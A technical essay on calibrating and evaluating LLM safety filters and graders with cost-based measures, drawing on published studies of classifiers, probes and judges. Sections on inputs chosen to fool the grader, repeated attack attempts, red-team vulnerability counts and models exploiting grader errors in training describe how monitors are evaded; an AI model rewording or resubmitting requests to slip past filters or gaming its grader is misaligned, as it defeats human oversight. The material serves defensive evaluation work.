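False alarms accumulate when a filter checks every turn of a conversation. If each turn has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 2% of harmless 20-turn conversations will trigger one. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) therefore set the threshold using whole conversations, counting a false alarm if a harmless conversation crosses it at any point. Their method can guarantee a chosen false-alarm rate, either on average over calibration sets or with high probability for the one set the filter's owner has. It can limit misses instead if the owner has enough harmful examples.

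Both guarantees depend on new conversations resembling the calibration data, and neither ensures that the filter will be useful. On conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave, the filters that used Llama Guard's scores caught fewer than 80% of the harmful cases, even with generous false-alarm limits.

### Coarse scores

Meeting a budget also requires sufficiently fine-grained scores. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used three models to score emails for phishing and spam. BERT, a small language model trained for the task, produced 1,176 different scores. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which were only prompted for a probability, produced 11 and 10.

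Bista and colleagues aimed for a 1% false-alarm rate and compared two ways of choosing the threshold. The first used a quantile of the scores on validation data. The second was a conformal rule that flags a new email only if at most 19 of 2,000 legitimate emails score as high or higher. The last column adds the normalized cost at β = 9.99, calculated from their published rates.

| Grader | Threshold rule | False alarms | Share of bad emails caught | Normalized cost |
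|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | validation | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.08 |
| BERT | conformal | 0.6% | 99.5% | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | validation | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | validation | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% | 0.45 |

With Claude, the threshold meant to flag 1% of legitimate emails flagged 4.0%. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave exactly the same result, because neither can separate emails with the same score. The quantile probably fell within a large group of emails with tied scores, so the rule flagged the whole group. A developer who counted the false alarms on the validation emails would likely have noticed the problem, so the conformal rule's advantage here may come more from how it handles ties than from its guarantee.

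GPT-4o's results show how a false-alarm budget can lead to a bad choice. Its scores allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or 1.5%, with nothing in between. A 1% budget rules out the 1.5% rate, even though that rate costs much less at these prices. An owner who had stated costs rather than a budget would have chosen 1.5% and caught 89% of the bad emails instead of 56%.

Finer scores help more than a better rule. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness and averaged three runs, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105. The conformal rule then caught 73.2% of bad emails, up from 28.5%, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% in both cases. Breaking ties at random also helped, but 17% of GPT-4o's decisions then depended on the random draw. In a safety filter, that would let someone resubmit a blocked message until it passed.

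Low false-positive limits also require many harmless examples. With a limit of 0.1%, the conformal rule cannot flag anything until it has at least 999 harmless examples.

### What two AI companies publish

Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, publish explicit weights. They chose each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 5 for misses, 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The data for setting the threshold included ordinary prompts and attacks but no harmless security questions, so the quantity they minimized was proportional to

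Pmiss + 10 × Pfa

This is the normalized detection cost at β = 10, so its threshold is again 2.3. It suits both an owner who expects one attack in 1,000 prompts and considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms, and an owner who expects one attack in 10,000 and considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues explain that attacks are very rare and that they almost never want to flag ordinary prompts, but they do not separate how common attacks are from how bad each error is, so a reader could not tell how the weights should change if attacks became more common.

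The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing very high miss rates. For one kind of probe, the change lowered misses on short attacks from 17.6% to 11.4% and raised false alarms on ordinary prompts from 0.11% to 0.5%. This is worthwhile if β, the weight on the false-alarm rate relative to the miss rate, is below about 16. Revising the weights after seeing the results is reasonable, since few people can say in advance how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, but it means the published weights depend partly on the results. The study informed the probes that Google uses in Gemini, though those may have different weights.

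The low weight for security questions is not necessarily unfair to security professionals, because the weights apply to error rates and so also reflect how common each kind of prompt is. If harmless security questions were one twenty-fifth as common as ordinary prompts, weights of 2 for security questions and 50 for ordinary prompts would penalize each wrongly flagged prompt equally.

Anthropic's papers give rates but no relative weights for flagged traffic and vulnerabilities. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system flagged 0.05% of traffic, and that people paid to break it found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. A serious vulnerability was a method that got harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions. An earlier system flagged only 0.036% of traffic but had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. Without weights, these figures can't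 show which system makes better decisions, and the difference in vulnerabilities could easily be chance. The final system has a clearer advantage in computation, using about an eighth as much.

An overall rate also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers reduced this problem. A chemist who has a quarter of their legitimate questions refused may consider the harm more serious than user frustration, which is how Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it.

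### When people disagree about costs

The company that runs a filter usually sets the threshold, which implies how much weight a missed harmful answer gets relative to a blocked harmless request. The company loses customers when it blocks harmless requests, while the victims of a harmful answer are often people who never used the product. Its commercial interests can therefore lead it to give misses too little weight, although fear of a scandal or a lawsuit can push the other way. It seems better for people responsible for preventing the harm, such as a safety team or a regulator, to set the weight and publish it. Engineers can then measure the error rates and calculate the threshold.

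People can agree on a decision without agreeing exactly how to weigh missed harmful content against false flags. The table compares Hu's nine general-purpose models with flagging nothing and flagging everything, and shows which option has the lowest expected loss when 1% of content is harmful. It is again calculated from the published rates at the default cutoffs.

| Price of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest choice |
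|---|---|
| below 7.5 | flag nothing |
| 7.5 to 72 | gpt-4.1-mini |
| 72 to 82 | gpt-5.4-mini |
| 82 to 710 | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 710 to 960 | Gemma-2-9B |
| above 960 | flag everything |

If one person considers a miss as bad as 15 false alarms and another considers it as bad as 60, both should choose gpt-4.1-mini, so their disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If the second person says 300, the choice depends on which ratio is used, and the evaluator should report both results instead of averaging the two opinions. The ratios at which the best choice changes are approximate. Gemma and Qwen2.5-32B, for example, differ by only about one percentage point in misses, which could be chance.

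Uncertainty about the prior matters just as much. If 0.1% of messages are harmful instead of 1%, every figure in the table for how many false alarms a miss is worth rises about tenfold. Someone who believes that between one message in 10,000 and one in 1,000 is harmful, and that a miss is worth 100 to 1,000 false alarms, has a β between 1 and 100 and a threshold between 0 and 4.6. Better data on how often harm occurs may narrow the range of thresholds more than further argument about how many false alarms a miss is worth.

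### Release decisions

When a release test is meant to detect unsafe models, releasing an unsafe model is a miss and holding back a safe one is a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should hold back any model with at least a 1/21, or about 5%, chance of being unsafe. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%. A model with a 15% chance of being unsafe should be held back in both cases, but one with a 3% chance should be held back only when a miss is 100 times as bad.

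Setting a threshold is harder for a release decision than for a filter. A release decision happens once, there is no long record of comparable releases for calculating a prior, and people have to judge what the test results imply about harm in use. The 5% and 1% limits therefore apply to people's judgment of a probability about the model, which no single grader can supply.

Grader errors also distort the test results. If a grader has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 20%, and a model misbehaves in a share m of test conversations, the grader will on average flag

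0.01 + 0.79 × m

of them. A model that misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations gets a score of 1.08%, and one that misbehaves five times as often gets 1.40%. A rule that blocks release above 1% would hold back both, and would probably hold back a model that never misbehaved about half the time.

Subtracting the expected false alarms requires a very precise estimate of their rate. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected result would be too low by 0.13 percentage points, which is more than the first model's rate of misbehavior. For rare failures, it is safer for people to read every flagged conversation. The first model would have about 43 flagged conversations in a test of 4,000. People would also have to read a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate the misses.

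Comparing two models with the same grader is more reliable, because the constant 0.01 cancels. The comparison fails if the grader wrongly flags a larger share of the new model's harmless answers or misses a larger share of its harmful ones.

### Inputs chosen to fool the grader

A log-likelihood ratio compares how often a score occurs among harmful messages with how often it occurs among harmless ones. People who want to get past a filter can reword harmful messages until they score lower, and a ratio measured on ordinary harmful messages then understates the danger of a low score. Bista and colleagues point out that such attacks change the miss rate but not the guarantee on false alarms. A filter can therefore stay within its false-alarm limit while missing harmful messages from people trying to evade it.

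In the Google DeepMind study, the probe selected for further tests missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks and 42.5% of those that another model had reworded to avoid detection. At the probe's 0.7% false-alarm rate on short prompts, this raises its normalized cost at β = 10 from 0.16 to 0.49. The miss rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a filter, rose less, from 8.6% to 20.7%.

An owner should measure miss rates separately for ordinary and disguised messages, then weight each rate by the share of harm expected from that kind of message. If half of the harm comes from people who disguise their requests, the probe's weighted miss rate is about 26%. That share is hard to estimate because the most successful attackers do not appear in the filter's records, so a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

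Lowering the threshold helps only if the disguised messages still score higher than most harmless ones. Otherwise it adds false alarms and catches few more disguised messages, and the filter needs better evidence, such as the model's reply in addition to the user's message.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. The miss rate per message therefore understates the risk from a persistent attacker, and the owner may do better to assess whole accounts rather than single messages. Several messages that each fall below the threshold can together provide strong evidence, although adding their log-likelihood ratios would overstate that evidence if the messages are similar.

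Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much work an attack takes. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break Anthropic's final system, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Converting these hours into a detection cost would require estimating how many people are willing to spend 30 hours on an attack and how much harm they could do with a working method.

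## Designing a cost-based test for a grader

Most published tests of graders report error rates at a default cutoff, so readers have to guess how the graders would do at other priors and costs. An evaluator could measure this by adapting NIST's speaker-recognition evaluation.

### The protocol

The evaluator sets the target, the prior and the error costs before choosing any graders. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) advises selecting the measure before considering models or even datasets, and changing it after seeing the results only for a very good reason. The table shows a possible plan for testing filters meant to block help with cyberattacks.

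| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | a message that at least three of five trained reviewers call a request for help with an attack |
| Operating points | β = 10 and β = 100 |
| Thresholds | 2.30 and 4.61 |
| Partitions | short and long messages, each in English and in other languages |
| Items in each partition | 300 harmful and 30,000 benign |
| Main result | actual cost, averaged over both operating points and all four partitions |

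In a test of verifiers, the target would be a correct answer, and the partitions could be based on subject, answer length and the model that wrote the answer.

The evaluator gives participants a labelled development set for fitting a calibration map. Without that map, a reward model's scores have no zero point and can't serve as log-likelihood ratios. Participants then receive the test items without labels and return one log-likelihood ratio for each.

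NIST forbids participants to listen to the test recordings or to use information from one trial when scoring another. A test of graders needs the same rules. A grader that saw all the test items together might estimate the share of targets, which a filter can't do from a single message. The evaluator should also use unpublished items and replace them after each round, because companies that run commercial models may keep the messages they receive.

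The evaluator applies the thresholds to every partition and reports the actual cost, the minimum cost and, for users with other priors and costs, Cllr. The minimum cost is worth calculating both with one threshold for all partitions and with a separate threshold for each. If only separate thresholds give a low cost, the same score means different things in different partitions.

The test set also needs checking for superficial cues that predict the labels. In speech research, Ferrer and colleagues suggest training a classifier on only the silent parts of recordings. If it can predict the labels, the recording conditions are correlated with them. A similar check for graders would train a classifier on message length and formatting alone. If its normalized cost is well below 1, a grader could do well on the test without understanding the messages.

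No published test of LLM graders appears to include all these steps, though one may exist. Some studies include parts of the protocol. Li scored calibrated panels of judges on held-out labels, but mainly used log loss and the Brier score, which do not fix an operating point. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind stated error weights but set the thresholds themselves. Hu varied the prior and the costs but kept each model's default cutoff. Forensic researchers are further ahead. According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), a 2024 review found Cllr in every publication it covered on identifying authors by writing style.

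### Thirty errors of each kind

The numbers of items in the plan come from *Doddington's rule of 30*, which requires at least 30 errors of a given kind before that error rate is treated as reliable. If errors are independent, a count of 30 has a standard deviation of about √30, or 5.5, which is 18% of the count. The true rate is then within about 30% of the measured rate nine times in ten.

The number of messages needed to expect 30 errors is 30 divided by the error rate. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires 30,000 benign messages, and a miss rate of 10% requires 300 harmful ones. The four partitions together need 120,000 benign and 1,200 harmful messages.

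Existing benchmarks are much smaller. Hu's Safety-Flag has about 700 benign items. A grader that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, which would add 0.4 to its normalized cost at β = 100.

Following the rule can also mean collecting more items than a decision requires. With 300 harmful items, the miss rate contributes a standard error of about 0.017 to the normalized cost. With 30,000 benign items, the false-alarm rate contributes 0.018 at β = 100 but only 0.002 at β = 10. An evaluator who only needs results at β = 10 could therefore use 3,000 benign items. The false-alarm contribution would rise to 0.006, still well below that of the miss rate, even though the test would contain only about three false alarms.

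Reviewers need to read only the flagged messages among the 30,000 presumed benign. If the evaluator draws the messages at random from ordinary traffic and 0.1% of that traffic is harmful, about 30 of them will be harmful. A filter with a 10% miss rate flags about 27 of these, along with about 30 benign messages. Counting all 57 as false alarms would nearly double the measured false-alarm rate, but reviewers can correct it by reading those 57. The harmful messages that the filter passes hardly affect this rate. To measure misses, the evaluator needs a separate collection of harmful messages.

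Brümmer and de Villiers also apply the rule to calibration data, so participants need development sets of a similar size. NIST paired every speaker with every other to get more non-target trials. An evaluator of verifiers could similarly pair answers with the reference solutions to other problems, but a verifier would reject those pairs far more easily than it rejects real mistakes.

### Items that are not independent

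The rule of 30 assumes that errors are independent, and Brümmer and de Villiers ask whether several scores from one speaker are independent. Test sets for graders often contain several answers to one prompt or many attacks built from one template. If a filter wrongly flags one version of a message, it will probably flag the others.

Suppose that the 30,000 benign items are ten versions each of 3,000 messages, and that errors on versions of the same message have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the error rate is then higher by a factor of

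1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The 30,000 items are only as informative as about 8,100 independent ones, and the 30 false alarms count as about eight. The formula is the same one that gave the number of effective votes in a panel of judges, and it has the same kind of upper limit: however many versions of a message the evaluator writes, together they are never more informative than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent items.

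To get a reliable interval, Ferrer and colleagues recommend a *bootstrap* that keeps each group together. The evaluator draws 3,000 messages at random from the original 3,000, allowing repeats, and includes all ten versions of each message drawn. The evaluator then calculates the cost on this new set and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the costs form the interval. To compare two graders, the evaluator calculates the difference between their costs on each new set.

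The method needs many groups. If all the harmful messages come from five templates, no calculation can show how the filter would perform on a sixth.

### Estimating how often a behavior occurs

A developer deciding whether to release a model may want to know how often it misbehaves, rather than which conversations contain the misbehavior. The share that a judge flags is a biased answer. Let m be the true rate, a the judge's false-alarm rate and b its miss rate. The judge flags a share 1 − b of the bad conversations and a share a of the others, so the total share flagged is

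p = m × (1 − b) + (1 − m) × a = a + (1 − a − b) × m

Solving for m gives

m = (p − a) / (1 − a − b)

The *Rogan–Gladen correction* estimates how common something is from the results of an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for disease screening. If a judge flags 3% of conversations, with a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 20%, the true rate is (0.03 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.20), or about 1.3%. About two thirds of the flagged conversations are false alarms.

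The developer has to estimate a and b from labelled conversations, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − m)² × a(1 − a)/n₀ + m² × b(1 − b)/n₁] / (1 − a − b)²

n is the number of conversations the judge scored without human labels, n₀ is the number labelled good, and n₁ is the number labelled bad. The table applies the formula to the example with n = 10,000. It leaves out a small adjustment Lee and colleagues make for small samples.

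| Labelled good conversations | Labelled bad conversations | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| error rates known exactly | error rates known exactly | 0.9% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% to 2.5% |
| 300 | 100 | 0% to 3.3% |

Nearly all the added uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, the estimate would fall by half, to 0.6%. If the miss rate were 30% instead of 20%, the estimate would rise only to 1.5%. The developer should therefore label many more good conversations than bad ones. A shortcut from Lee and colleagues gives a ratio of about ten good conversations to each bad one here, but it uses the flagged share in place of the true rate. Minimizing the full formula gives a ratio of about 27.

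### Whether the judge is worth using

With 1,100 labels, the corrected interval runs from 0.1% to 2.5%, even though it also uses 10,000 verdicts from the judge. If people instead labelled 1,100 random conversations and ignored the judge, the interval around the same 1.3% would be narrower, from 0.6% to 1.9%.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats using human labels alone. If half of the answers are correct and the judge is equally good at recognizing correct and incorrect ones, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

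*Prediction-powered inference* avoids this problem by starting from the human labels. In the version called PPI++, the estimate is

average human label + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled items − judge's average on labelled items)

If the judge flags more of the unlabelled items than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample probably contained too few bad conversations, and the second term adjusts for that. The weight λ depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. In the example, 1,100 random labels and 10,000 verdicts give an interval from 0.7% to 1.9%, slightly narrower than the interval from the labels alone.

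Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible in large samples. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Intervals from the raw verdicts were much too narrow and in several cases never contained the true win rate.

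The advantage over the Rogan–Gladen correction is clear, but the judges seem to have contributed nothing. Each comparison had about 41 to 49 labels, and the usual formula gives an interval 0.24 to 0.26 wide from that many labels alone. The judges were weak, with 1 − a − b between 0.14 and 0.46.

Scores finer than pass or fail can make the estimated average more accurate. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fit a calibration map from a cheap judge's scores to expensive labels, average the calibrated scores and correct that average using the labelled cases. On 9,999 pairs of answers, their method's typical error was 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the Rogan–Gladen correction using the best cutoff between pass and fail.

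The one real advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it still works when the share of targets differs between the labelled and unlabelled items, because it uses only the judge's error rates. A calibration map depends on the share in the labelled items. When Landesberg and Narayan changed the share of targets in the labelled data to 30%, against 51% in the test data, their estimate was too low by 0.14, while the average error of the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed below 0.007. A developer who can label a random sample of the new conversations should use PPI++ or a calibration map, and one who has only an old labelled set should use the Rogan–Gladen correction.

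The miss rate is hard to estimate when bad examples are scarce. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while restricting the error rates to a plausible range. The result depends partly on that range.

### Comparing two models with one judge

Using the same error rates for two models saves labels, but it can't repair a comparison that the judge got wrong. The false-alarm rate a cancels, and the corrected difference is

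m_A − m_B = (p_A − p_B) / (1 − a − b)

For any judge better than chance, the divisor is between 0 and 1. The correction can enlarge the difference but never reverse it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where correcting a judge's verdicts with shared error rates made the estimate worse. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The correction increased that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (1 − a − b = 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38).

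With separate labels for each model, PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but the interval still excluded the true difference. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting 1 − a − b for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models. This check does not guarantee an accurate comparison. On mathematics questions, the judge's quality did not clearly differ between the two models, yet the shared correction still produced an 8.9-point gap when the true gap was 0.3 points.

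### Disputed labels

Harm and quality, unlike the identity of a speaker, can depend on who is asked. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that an agreed procedure settles their disagreements. They acknowledge that otherwise the target may have to be a distribution of opinions.

The best reply is to define the target as something reviewers do. In the example plan, the target is whether at least three of five reviewers gave a certain answer, which is a matter of fact. The test then measures how well a grader predicts that panel's answers. If using a panel with different views would change the ranking of the graders, the evaluator should publish both rankings.

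A panel also makes the labels less noisy, which is essential at strict operating points. If one reviewer wrongly calls 1% of benign messages harmful, that reviewer's normalized cost at β = 100 is at least 1, which is no better than no filter. If reviewers' mistakes were independent, which is an optimistic assumption, three of five such reviewers would wrongly call the same benign message harmful only about once in 100,000 benign messages.

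For essays and other matters of taste, a majority label discards how divided the reviewers were. The evaluator can instead compare the grader's probability with the share of reviewers who preferred an answer. If reviewers split 70 to 30 on every pair, the best possible log loss is 0.61, so the evaluator should judge a grader against that figure rather than zero.

Ferrer and colleagues discuss a similar problem in emotion recognition, where annotators often disagree. They ask whether a user would consider an output wrong if a reasonable minority of annotators had chosen it. If not, the measure shouldn't penalize it. Someone evaluating a grader could likewise report disputed items separately and assign a lower cost to errors on them.

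### Wrong reference answers

Answer keys can be wrong, even for mathematics and physics problems that have right answers. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. If an agent solved 49 of them, one faulty reference solution could double its measured error rate from 2% to 4%.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks. Faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the apparent model errors audited. If that share applied to a model marked wrong on 10% of problems, the model's true error rate would be about 4%. On two of the benchmarks, grader mistakes were the main problem.

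A faulty key can also distort a comparison of verifiers, because it rewards a verifier that repeats the key's mistake and penalizes one that works out the right answer. The penalty can be large under Cllr. In a test with 300 targets, one mislabeled target with a log-likelihood ratio of −10 adds 0.024 to Cllr, while the same item adds 0.003 to the miss rate.

Experts should therefore recheck the items where a confident grader and the key disagree. But rechecking only those items favors the grader, because every correction to the key removes one of the grader's apparent errors, while mistakes the grader and the key share stay hidden. The evaluator should mix in a random sample of the other items and not tell the experts which are which.

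This works as long as the experts can recognize the right answer. For problems beyond them, the evaluator needs labels that don't depend on their judgment, such as proofs that a computer can check or correct solutions with deliberately inserted errors. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so they belong in a separate partition.

### Models that adapt to the grader

Ordinary speakers don't change their voices to suit a detector, whereas a model in training can learn to exploit a grader's errors.

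Spoofing in speaker recognition, where an attacker uses synthetic or recorded speech to imitate someone, partly resembles a model exploiting its grader. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) combines a speaker detector with a detector of fake speech. The fake-speech detector's raw scores had a high Cllr, which calibration greatly reduced. Evaluators can test such a system on known attacks, but a model trained against a grader keeps finding new ones.

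The best available way to test a grader for use in training is to measure its cost separately at each stage of training. The evaluator trains a model against each grader, saves copies of the model during training, and measures the grader's cost on answers from every copy. A grader whose cost rises from 0.2 to 0.9 is a poor choice for training, even if it had the lowest cost at the start. This test takes a lot of compute, and a different model or a longer training run could still expose errors that it missed.

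The grader's owner can also check the calibration during training. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 labels for each new model and testing whether the average difference between the labels and the calibrated scores is zero. In their experiment, the calibration map passed this test for three models or prompts but failed for one instructed to be unhelpful, overrating its answers by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. The labels came from GPT-5 rather than people. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 0.065.

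A check of this size can detect only fairly large errors. If the differences between scores and labels have a standard deviation of 0.2, a check with 100 labels will detect an average shift of 0.06 about four times in five. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest comparing scores and labels within ten score bands when more detail is needed.

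When the model exploits the grader's errors, the resulting answers will be among those with the highest rewards, so the owner should check the highest-reward answers separately. If people read 300 randomly chosen accepted answers and find no mistakes, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is below 1% with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the version of the model that wrote the answers.
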